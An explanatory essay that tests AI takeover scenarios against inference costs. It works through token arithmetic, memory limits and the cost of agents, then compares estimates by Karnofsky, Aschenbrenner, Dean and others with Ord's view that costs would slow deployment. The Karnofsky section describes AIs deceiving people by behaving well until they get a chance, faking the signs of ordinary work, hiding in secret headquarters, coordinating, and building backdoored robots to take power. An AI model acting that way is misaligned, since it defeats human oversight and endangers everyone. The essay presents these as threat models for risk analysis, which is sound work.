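# Do AI takeover scenarios survive realistic inference costs and compute budgets?

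## What it takes to run an AI agent

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its wishes. It is the extreme case of loss of control, which means that humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Many scenarios for how a takeover could happen assume that once one sufficiently capable system exists, its developer, a thief, or the system itself can run vast numbers of copies cheaply. The police could deal with one AI that has the skills of a good hacker, but ten million of them working day and night towards the same end might be a different kind of threat. Whether anyone could run that many depends on chips, electricity and money.

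An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which takes weeks or months on a great many chips. Inference is running the finished model to get output. Developers pay for training once per model and for inference every time someone uses it. The same chips can do both jobs, which is why the copies in many scenarios appear all at once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the chips that trained a frontier model can start serving copies of it as soon as training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number of those copies in the millions.

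### Counting the arithmetic

Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For every token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the standard rule of thumb is that a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these, the rule applies only to the active parameters (Erdil 2025, *Inference economics of language models*).

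AI hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is hardware with the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a newer chip that is 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example because its size is public. NVIDIA (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Each token therefore takes about 2 × 104 billion = 208 billion FLOP, and an H100 running at its full rated speed could process about 4,800 tokens per second. Operators get far less in practice. When the research group Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy in 2025, it assumed that chips achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed during inference. For Kimi K3, that would mean roughly 240 to 1,400 tokens per second per chip.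 For closed models, outsiders also have to guess the size. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI's GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, or 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

### Memory, and the trade between speed and number

Much of the missing arithmetic is lost while the chip waits for memory. When a model reads a prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together, and arithmetic often limits the speed. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. Memory therefore limits the speed of writing, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*.

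Erdil's simplest case puts this in one line. Take a model with N parameters of p bytes each, on a chip that moves B bytes and performs C operations per second, serving b copies together. A copy here means one running instance of the model, working on its own stream of tasks. Then

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

where the left-hand term is the time for fetching parameters and the right-hand term the time for arithmetic. Only the arithmetic grows with the number of copies, because all the copies can use the parameters while they pass through the chip.

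*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the H100's speed as 989.5 trillion FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. For a model with 30 billion parameters, all active and stored at two bytes each, fetching the 60 gigabytes of weights takes 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds. A single copy would therefore write about 56 tokens per second and leave the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Copies on the same chip can share each fetch of the weights, so a hundred of them would also write about 56 tokens per second *each*. At around 295 copies, the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch, and every additional copy slows the rest. This sharing is the main technical basis for the idea that copies are cheap, because the next few hundred add little to the cost of running the first.

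The additional copies can share the same hardware only while their conversations are short. Each copy needs its own working memory, the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token the copy has processed so far. Copies on separate tasks cannot share this cache, and it grows with every token. Singh calculates that one copy of Llama-3-70B, an older open model from Meta, needs 42 gigabytes of cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, more than half the memory of an H100. In the 30-billion-parameter example, the parameters leave 20 gigabytes free. At 0.2 megabytes of cache per token (between Singh's figures for the small and mid-sized Llama 3 models), that holds about 100,000 tokens in total, enough for a hundred chats of a thousand tokens each or one agent far into a long task.

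Engineers have made real progress on this problem over the years. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a working memory of fixed size, however long the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that a copy with a million tokens of context needs about 24 gigabytes, against some 2.5 terabytes for a conventional design of the same depth and width. The estimate depends on two dimensions that Moonshot did not publish, but even a severalfold error would leave a large saving. But memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (on one standard measure) rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so a forecast that converts them directly into numbers of agents can be too high. For this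 reason, Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, switches to memory bandwidth when it moves from training models to running them.

Dean's forecast also has the clearest illustration of how the same hardware can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. In this hypothetical example, 1,000 specialised inference chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, with the combined arithmetic throughput of 100,000 H100s, run a model with 10 trillion parameters. If the chips run as many copies as their memory allows, they run 440,000 at 45 tokens per second each. If each instance of the model is instead spread over ten chips and shared by only ten copies, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15. The faster setup produces less in total because fewer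 copies share each pass through the parameters.

Generation speed is also limited. Chips that split a model between them have to exchange results at every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, can generate at most about 215 tokens per second on H100s, however much the operator pays.

### Why an agent uses more tokens than a chatbot

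Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent works in a loop. The model writes an instruction to a software tool, such as to open a file or run a test. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the whole conversation goes back into the model so that it can choose the next step. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing the cost of coding agents, attributes that cost to the number of calls and the amount of text replayed at each. Both grow as the agent works, because each round adds another call and makes the conversation longer. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long after 50 rounds, about the size of a novel, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or roughly 2.5 million. Doubling the number of rounds would raise the total to about 10 million.

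Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by running eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, the agents used 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning task about code, and 1,200 times as many as a coding chat of several rounds. Nearly all of the extra tokens were input.

These multiples overstate the difference in computation. Providers keep the cache from earlier rounds, so the old text does not have to pass through all the parameters again, and they charge much less for that text. The 2-FLOP rule then applies mainly to the new tokens. But the cache must be stored, and the chip still reads it for each new token the model writes. Bai and colleagues studied one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in detail and found that rereading cached text was still the largest expense at every stage of the work, even at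 the discounted rate.

Agents also waste some of what they spend. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. The more expensive runs were no more accurate, but involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Agents also generally spent more on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, apparently because they could not tell when to give up.

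Long reasoning adds to the total by increasing output. Many recent models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This is a form of inference scaling, which means getting better results by spending more computation each time the model is used. Forethought notes that if each task takes 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

The number of tokens a job takes varies between models and can fall as models improve. *LARK* (2026) had recent models write small programs for AI chips and prove them correct, which is far harder than ordinary bug-fixing. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded on every program in one set, using an average of 107 million input tokens per program. GLM 5.3, a weaker Chinese model, averaged 374 million on the same set, and a smaller GLM model averaged over a billion on a different set. The weaker models used the extra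 tokens on failed attempts.

### From computing power to a workforce

The size of an AI workforce comes down to one division:

**number of AI workers = available computing power ÷ computing power per worker**

The numerator depends on how many chips exist, who controls them and what share of them runs models. The denominator is the compute needed per token multiplied by the number of tokens a worker uses. It is much harder to estimate, partly because "worker" can mean either a single copy of the AI or a human-equivalent, which is the amount of AI running that does the work of one full-time person on tasks the AI can do.

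Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many tokens equal a person's workday. One estimate is based on thinking speed, which is around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The other is based on software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on each, so eight hours of such tasks come to between 800,000 and 8 million. One of Dean's slow copies, writing 45 tokens per second around the clock, produces 3.9 million a day. That equals the work of 16 people if measured by thinking speed, but half a person at the top of the task-based range. Two writers who agree on the number of chips and copies can therefore still differ thirtyfold on the size of the workforce.

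Epoch AI's estimate of millions of digital workers applies only to tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI warns that this does not mean millions of replaceable employees, since there was much that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of inference. A common measure of this limit is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete in half of its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a one-hour time horizon may do the work of a thousand people on hour-long jobs but be unable to replace even one person on a year-long project.

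Whether anyone would choose to run an AI worker depends on its cost ratio, which is the cost of having the AI do a task divided by what a person would be paid for it. When the ratio is above 1, a person is cheaper. In Epoch AI's example, a software engineer earns $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 would do for $1 to $10, a ratio between 0.01 and 0.2. An AI that had to pay its own way would face the same limit as a company, though a government or an AI using stolen chips might ignore it.

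Views of AI takeover differ on how much running costs and the number of copies matter. On one view, a capable AI could be run so cheaply and in such numbers that the numbers alone would make a takeover feasible. On another, running costs will keep the first dangerous systems few and expensive, which makes a takeover less likely or at least later. On a third, the number of copies hardly matters because a takeover would not require many.

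## The view that takeover follows from millions of cheap copies

Older arguments about AI takeover usually started from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, which could invent new weapons or manipulate people in ways they could not resist. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI no smarter than people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so much of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to imagine highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as the people on Earth and multiplying fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that anyone who would worry about that planet should worry about an equally large population of AIs.

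### Three hundred million workers from one training run

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the computing needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training the first system able to do nearly any remote job would take 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. If the developer then spent as much computation on running the system as on training it, it would get

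10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds

of work, or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is 300 million copies. Karnofsky compares this with 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and with more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

These inputs are for an early arrival, around 2036. The running cost is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training run is ten times her central estimate of what developers could manage by then. Both choices raise the number of copies, but Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout would give even more, at a later date. Even if copies cost 100 times more to run, the developer could still run 3 million, over ten times as many workers as Google or Intel employed.

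The copies need little compute only in comparison with the training run. If chips run inference at 5% to 30% of their rated speed, as Epoch AI assumed, each copy would need between a third of an H100 and two H100s. Training the system within a year would take about 80 million H100s if they ran at 40% of their rated speed, as Dean assumes for training. A developer with that many chips could run an enormous workforce on them under almost any assumptions.

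The company would still need access to the chips after training, though. If it owns them, it keeps them, but if it rented them, it may have spent its whole budget. Running out of money would probably cause only a short delay, since investors who had paid for a speculative training run would have a much better reason to pay for the finished AI workers.

### From numbers to power

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs want to overthrow humanity and that they coordinate, and asks whether they could win.

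In Karnofsky's main scenario, humans do most of the work of multiplying AIs because it is profitable. Companies run hundreds of millions of copies and let them help make business decisions and perhaps control robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, much as a discontented population avoids doomed local revolts until a revolution has a real chance. They also earn money as scientists, engineers and traders. Karnofsky argues that they could use this money to buy or rent more hardware, and that their research could fit more copies on each chip, so the population might soon reach billions.

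The obvious defence is to switch off the servers, so the AIs would need at least one "headquarters" where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies, won over by money, threats or promises, could rent or buy the property in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to notice. The AIs might instead stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend some territory or strike a deal with a government.

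From this base they could develop weapons, build robots with hidden back doors, and become dangerous enough that humans would hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. When the AIs at the headquarters attacked humanity, AIs elsewhere could join in. People who shut down those other AIs would lose the labour and machines they needed to fight back.

A common objection is that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate with each other, the comparison that matters is all AIs against all humans. Such cooperation is plausible among copies of a single model, which share the same training. It is a much stronger assumption for rival models from different developers, and without it the 300 million copies cannot be counted as a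 single force.

Running costs matter most at the step where the AIs buy hardware. Suppose the cost ratio is 0.1, so that a copy's work sells for ten times what the copy costs to run. Each copy can then pay for itself and nine others. At a ratio above 1, every additional copy loses money and the growth never starts. Karnofsky gives no ratio. Nor does he say how far the price of skilled work would fall once hundreds of millions of new workers were competing to sell it. The copies that companies run for their own purposes avoid this problem, because humans have already paid for them. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest where the AIs only have to redirect an existing workforce, and weaker where they have to finance one. (He also sketches a route that begins with a single AI and so depends less on numbers at the start.)

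### Why training compute implies many copies

Karnofsky's two figures come from a forecast, but the connection between them follows from the way developers build current models. Take a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens of text. Running it costs about 2N FLOP per token. In training, the chips do the same calculation and then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. The total is about 6N per token. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same threefold difference. So:

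- compute for the training run ≈ 6 × N × D
- compute for each token of use ≈ 2 × N
- tokens of use from one training run's compute ≈ 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The computation used to train a model is enough to run it on about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, whatever the model's size.

For example, if a model is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the compute used for the training run could generate 30 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives 10 trillion as the typical order of magnitude for training tokens when OpenAI was producing about 100 billion tokens a day. If a human workday corresponds to 1 million tokens, 30 trillion tokens is 30 million workdays, or 120,000 years of work at 250 days a year. At 10 million tokens per workday, it is 12,000 years. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could do all this work in the next 100 days, equivalent to 300,000 people working every day,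 or 30,000 at 10 million tokens per workday.

Both results are somewhat too high, because chips usually get closer to their rated speed in training than in use. If they reach 40% of that speed in training and 5% to 30% in use, the yield falls from three times the training data to between 0.4 and 2.3 times.

Lukas Finnveden, also of Open Philanthropy, took the argument further in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Under the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, developers get the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model with ten times the parameters then needs ten times the text, so training it takes 100 times the compute, while running it takes only ten times the compute per token. If both training runs take the same time, the larger model's cluster must have 100 times the computing power, so it can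 generate ten times as many tokens per second with its model as the smaller cluster can with the smaller one. Developers who train larger models can therefore run more copies on their own chips, even though each copy needs more compute.

Smaller training runs still leave a surplus, because more of the world's chips are free to run the trained model. Finnveden estimated a rough minimum by assuming that a model trains for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed at the time. Those chips could then produce about 23 million tokens per second, or around 500,000 streams of text at 50 tokens per second each.

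The Chinchilla rule also gives a check on Karnofsky's figure of 300 million worker-years. Under the rule, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would produce a model with about 90 trillion parameters, trained on 1.8 quadrillion tokens. Running that model with the same amount of compute would yield 5.5 quadrillion tokens of work. That is 22 million worker-years if a workday takes 1 million tokens, or 2.2 million if it takes 10 million. These totals are lower than Karnofsky's because, at 10^14 FLOP/s, such a model would write only about one token every two seconds, which is slow even for a person thinking. His total therefore requires a much more efficient model than the rule gives. Developers can get closer to this by training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, which takes more compute to train and less to run.

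Finnveden instead concluded from the surplus that when AI first contributes more to AI research than people do, an average token will still be worth less than a second of an expert's thought. This is because even 23 million tokens per second is far more than the number of human AI researchers thinking in any given second. The first very large AI populations would therefore consist of mediocre or specialised workers, whose individual steps humans could check fairly easily. Finnveden expected this to help with safety only until better systems followed, after a limited time.

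A later comment on the post pointed out that with inference scaling, the result might not look like "lots of mediocre thinking". Finnveden replied that many weak steps adding up to a strong answer still fit the description. In either case, using more inference per copy reduces the number of copies that can run.

### From GPT-4 to a country of geniuses

Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, made the calculation for a real model, GPT-4, in 2023. He estimated that OpenAI had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train it over about 115 days, so the chips must have delivered 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson used the Chinchilla rule to infer about 500 billion parameters, which means each token takes 10^12 FLOP. The training chips could then produce 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

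Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. OpenAI does not seem to have followed this path. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5's active parameters is below Davidson's figure for GPT-4. Smaller models need less compute per token, so on this point Davidson's estimate of the number of copies was too low. On the other hand, 10 tokens per second was meant to cover all of a person's writing, speaking and thinking, and agents now use far more than that on many tasks.

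The most ambitious estimate of the number of copies comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI companies to have tens of millions of A100-equivalents by 2027 (the A100 is the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100) and assumed that each cost $1 per hour. At OpenAI's price for GPT-4 Turbo, about $0.03 per thousand tokens, that money would buy roughly a trillion tokens per hour. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens per minute, or 6,000 per hour, so the chips could run about 200 million human-equivalents. He reserved half of the chips for experiments, which left enough for 100 million AI researchers working day and night.

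The calculation applies a 2024 price to a much more capable future model. Aschenbrenner defends this by pointing out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release. He also argues that under the Chinchilla rule, the cost per token rises only with the square root of training compute, and that better algorithms could offset the rise. He presents the assumption that costs stay flat as a rough guess that "doesn't seem crazy". The price he uses includes OpenAI's margin, which makes the estimate more conservative.

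His figure for human thinking, 6,000 tokens per hour, has a larger effect. At $0.03 per thousand tokens, an AI researcher costs 18 cents an hour. If an eight-hour workday instead takes 1 million tokens, the cost rises to $3.75 an hour, and at 10 million it rises to $37.50. An AI would no longer be almost free at $37.50 an hour, though it could still undercut many professionals.

Aschenbrenner expects the copies to become faster as well. Using an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, he reckons that a developer can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. With k at about 5, 100 million researchers at 5 times human speed become about 1 million at 100 times human speed. Total output falls to about a fifth, but each researcher can finish a year of human work in a few days. Developers would also have to train only one worker, because the rest would be copies that already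 knew the job.

In Aschenbrenner's account, the copies do AI research until AI far exceeds human ability, and the resulting superintelligence would likely confer a decisive military advantage. His argument therefore relies on superintelligence, which Karnofsky tried to do without, and it depends on whether so many copies would have enough computing power for their experiments.

Dario Amodei popularised the idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* with the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He described an AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of instances running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Amodei judged that the slowdown from larger models had been roughly cancelled out by faster chips.

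In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei repeats that definition and turns it into a warning. He imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He writes that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if for some reason it chose to. He thinks that choice is far from inevitable, and most of his argument concerns how likely it is. He gives no calculation for the 50 million and does not estimate what running that many copies would cost. The closest he comes is to say that millions of instances match the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027.

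### AI 2027's copies and their speed

Dean shows far more of his calculations. In his hypothetical example, he gets both the 440,000 slow copies and the 1,000 fast ones by dividing up memory.

For the slow copies, each of the 1,000 chips holds the whole model and has 17.8 terabytes of memory. Dean stores the 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, which takes 5 terabytes, and reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes. The remaining 11 terabytes hold the key-value caches of 440 copies, at 25 gigabytes each. To write one more token for every copy, the chip has to read the parameters and all the caches, or 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes per second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

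For the fast copies, ten chips share one model and serve only ten copies. Together the chips can read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each round of tokens requires reading only about 5.3 terabytes. Each copy can therefore write around 1,350 tokens per second if the connections between the chips cause no delay.

Dean's model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. A conventional cache for 20,000 tokens would take about 250 gigabytes, so his figure of 25 gigabytes assumes a tenfold saving. That is reasonable, since the estimate for Kimi K3 implies a saving of about a hundredfold. But 20,000 tokens is a short conversation for an agent. At 100,000 tokens per copy, each chip would hold 88 copies instead of 440, and the total would drop from 440,000 to 88,000.

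For the end of 2027, Dean's summary and his detailed table disagree. The summary gives about 1 million copies, each thinking at 500 words per second, 50 times human speed. The table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens, or about 320 words, per second, which amounts to about 40% as much text in total. The table is the better source because Dean lists the chips and model size behind its figures.

Even the table's total depends on the rest of the scenario. Dean projects that the best model will shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while becoming vastly more capable, because automated researchers will make the software much more efficient. If automated research went slowly, the company would still be running the larger, more expensive model at the end of 2027.

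In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all of its human software engineers if it had to choose. AI 2027 has that kind of ability arriving in early 2027, more than a year before even the revised forecast. The change affects when the copies might exist, but not how many a given set of chips could run. A later date would probably mean more copies, as Karnofsky also argued, because developers would have more chips by then.

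### More copies and better copies

All these estimates give the number of copies the chips can run if the AI's ability is fixed. Epoch AI points out that additional chips can also train a better model, which gives AI workers an advantage over human workers. One training run serves every copy of an AI, whereas each additional human worker needs an education.

Epoch AI puts this into a formula. Let T be the compute that a developer spends on training and I the compute it spends on inference. Two assumptions lead to the result:

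- With the model fixed, doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much.
- A developer can exchange training for inference. A model with a tenth of the training compute can match the original's output if it uses 10^c times as much inference, where c measures how steep the exchange is.

Output is then proportional to I × T^c. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with considerable uncertainty. Suppose c is 1 and a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on training and the same on inference. Doubling only the inference compute doubles the output. Doubling both quadruples it, because the developer has twice as many copies and each produces twice as much with its chips. Increasing both tenfold would increase output a hundredfold.

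This strengthens Karnofsky's claim about hardware, because AIs that spend their earnings on chips can become more capable as well as more numerous. Epoch AI also models a simple economy in which AIs manufacture the chips themselves and reinvest everything they produce. In that model, growth keeps accelerating because each doubling of the stock of chips also raises its growth rate.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the exchange between training and inference usually works only over a few orders of magnitude, and that for any task there is presumably some amount of training beyond which more does not help. The calculation also assumes stable prices, although a large increase in AI output would push prices down. For a takeover, the weakest assumption is probably that doubling the number of copies doubles output. This suits customer service, where each copy answers a different caller, better than a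 secret plan or a single research problem, where a thousand copies may repeat one another's work. The better copies would also require another training run, so this advantage would build up over months, whereas a developer can start more copies of an existing model immediately.

### What each count assumes about running costs

The headline estimates for future systems range from 600,000 to 300 million copies, but they use different definitions of a copy. The table below converts them to the same two measures, 1 million and 10 million tokens per workday, for tasks that the AI can do.

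| Estimate | Number given | Running cost behind it | People's work, at 1 million / 10 million tokens per workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 300 million for a year | 10^14 FLOP/s per copy | 22 million / 2.2 million worker-years, under the Chinchilla rule |
| Davidson, for GPT-4 | 300,000 | 10^12 FLOP per token, 10 tokens per second | 260,000 / 26,000 |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 million | $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, 100 tokens per minute | 12 million / 1.2 million |
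| Dean, end of 2027 | 600,000 | 2 trillion parameters, 430 tokens per second | 22 million / 2.2 million |
| Amodei | 50 million | none given | not enough information |

Karnofsky's, Aschenbrenner's and Dean's estimates are within a factor of two of one another. Some of this agreement is coincidence, since Karnofsky has in mind a much larger training run in the 2030s. The headline numbers differ mostly because of how much thinking counts as one worker, and much less because of the cost of a token.

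A workforce of 1 to 22 million tireless experts would be larger than any AI company's, and probably large enough to transform research. But it would be well under 1% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. Karnofsky's comparison with a rival civilisation therefore requires the workforce to grow further, through cheaper copies or more chips.

Karnofsky states his running cost in a footnote. Davidson and Dean give enough detail for readers to redo their calculations, and Aschenbrenner gives a price. Amodei leaves the cost implicit. None of them started from measurements of what it costs to run an AI agent on a long job. Karnofsky's scenario has the AIs paying for their own expansion, but he does not say how much profit each copy would have to make.

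## The view that running costs make takeover less likely or later

Karnofsky, Aschenbrenner and others who estimate that there could be millions of AI copies assume that a model gains its ability in training and can then be run cheaply. In late 2024 OpenAI showed that a model can also gain ability by doing far more computation on each problem. Some people who take the risk of AI takeover seriously saw this as good news. If the first AI to match human experts does so only by reasoning at great length, its developer can run relatively few copies, and each might cost more than a human worker. Millions of cheap copies would then arrive later, or at least not all at once.

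Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has also studied what agents cost per hour of work, made the fullest case in his essay for Forethought. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, applied the idea to Karnofsky's scenario. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how many expert-level workers there would be at first. None of them argues that running costs rule out a takeover.

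### Puzzles at thousands of dollars each

OpenAI's o3 prompted this view when it was tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. The solver looks at a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2024, solved only 5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of o3 at two settings. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5%, using about 57 million tokens per puzzle and 172 times as much computation as the first setting. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the test, had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

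Because o3 had no public price, ARC Prize had to guess what the larger setting cost, and first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle. In spring 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimate to about $30,000 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*). In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560. The number of tokens stayed the same throughout, so the episode is better evidence of how much computation o3 used than of what that computation cost OpenAI. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which solved only 41% to 53% of the puzzles at its low and medium settings, according to The Decoder.

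### Exchanging training for inference

Ord wrote at a time when, according to press reports, much larger training runs were bringing only modest gains, perhaps because developers were running out of good text. Inference offered another route to the same ability. Ord's rule of thumb counts in powers of ten:

effective increase = increase in training + 0.7 × increase in inference

On this rule, using 10,000 times as much inference compute has about the same effect as using 600 times as much training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as much inference compute to make up the difference.

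Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' published results on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold saving in training compute requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference, but these two token counts differ by a factor of about 14 (10^1.2). Both figures fall within Epoch AI's older estimate of 10 to 100 times.

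The exchange works only within limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, each additional token helped less than the one before, until more tokens did not help. Newer models could use more tokens before reaching that point, but models with more training still scored higher at every inference budget. The benefit also varied by task. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, the larger of two related models gained five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. This weakens the hopeful view somewhat, because a developer probably cannot reach expert level just by running a small model for longer. It would also need a large training run, and would then have the chips from that run.

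### Fewer workers from the same chips

The rule behind the older counts still holds, so the compute that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens can run it for about 30 trillion. But a job may now take far more tokens. At 57 million tokens per puzzle, 30 trillion is enough for about 530,000 ARC puzzles. People would solve that many for $2.6 million, which is far less than a frontier training run costs.

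The exchange rate also roughly shows how many workers a developer loses by relying on inference. Suppose its chips could run 1 million expert-level workers if it trained a large model. If it instead trains with a tenth of the compute and uses 25 times as many tokens per job, the same chips can run only 40,000. If it also buys only a tenth of the chips, because the smaller training run needs no more, it can run 4,000. These figures are probably too low, because each token from a smaller model takes less computation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a tenth of the training compute gives a model about a third of the size, which would cut the computation per token to about a third and raise the two results to roughly 125,000 and 12,500.

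### Ord's argument

In the first version of his argument, from February 2025, Ord considers a future in which training stalls at about GPT-4's level while developers use 100 times as much inference on each task. He revised the argument that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), written for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and moved the stall up to GPT-5's level.

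The same chips could then run only 1% as many copies on the day a model is finished. Ord adds that the copies could lose speed instead, and might work at human speed or slower rather than at the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expected. The total work done per day is the same either way, but slower copies could give people more time to notice a takeover attempt and respond.

The first human-level systems would also be more expensive, because each tenfold increase in inference may make a job up to ten times as expensive. A system that cost a tenth as much as a human worker would cost ten times as much as the worker if it needed 100 times the inference, and few employers would want it. Ord thinks there could then be a period when safety researchers can study human-level AI, and political leaders can see it demonstrated, before it transforms society. During that period, the AIs in Karnofsky's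 scenario could not pay for their own expansion.

Ord's third point is that someone who steals a model's parameters, or weights, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. If inference makes up most of the total cost, the theft saves relatively little. The same goes for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A group without many chips could not run the model at scale even after obtaining it.

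The GovAI version is more cautious, arguing that inference scaling would "somewhat" reduce the value of stolen and open weights. It makes an exception for people who need only a few very good answers, for example about how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They could afford to spend heavily on each answer, and inference scaling would give them more models to choose from. According to both versions, training works best in one huge data centre, but inference can be spread over many smaller ones. Ord expects this to make it harder for governments to keep track of frontier models, and it would presumably also make it easier for an AI to run unnoticed.

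### Kidd's thousandfold cut

In early 2025 Kidd argued that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. He didn't show how he got this figure, but it matches a comparison in another of Ord's essays, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025). That essay put o3's cost at about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3.

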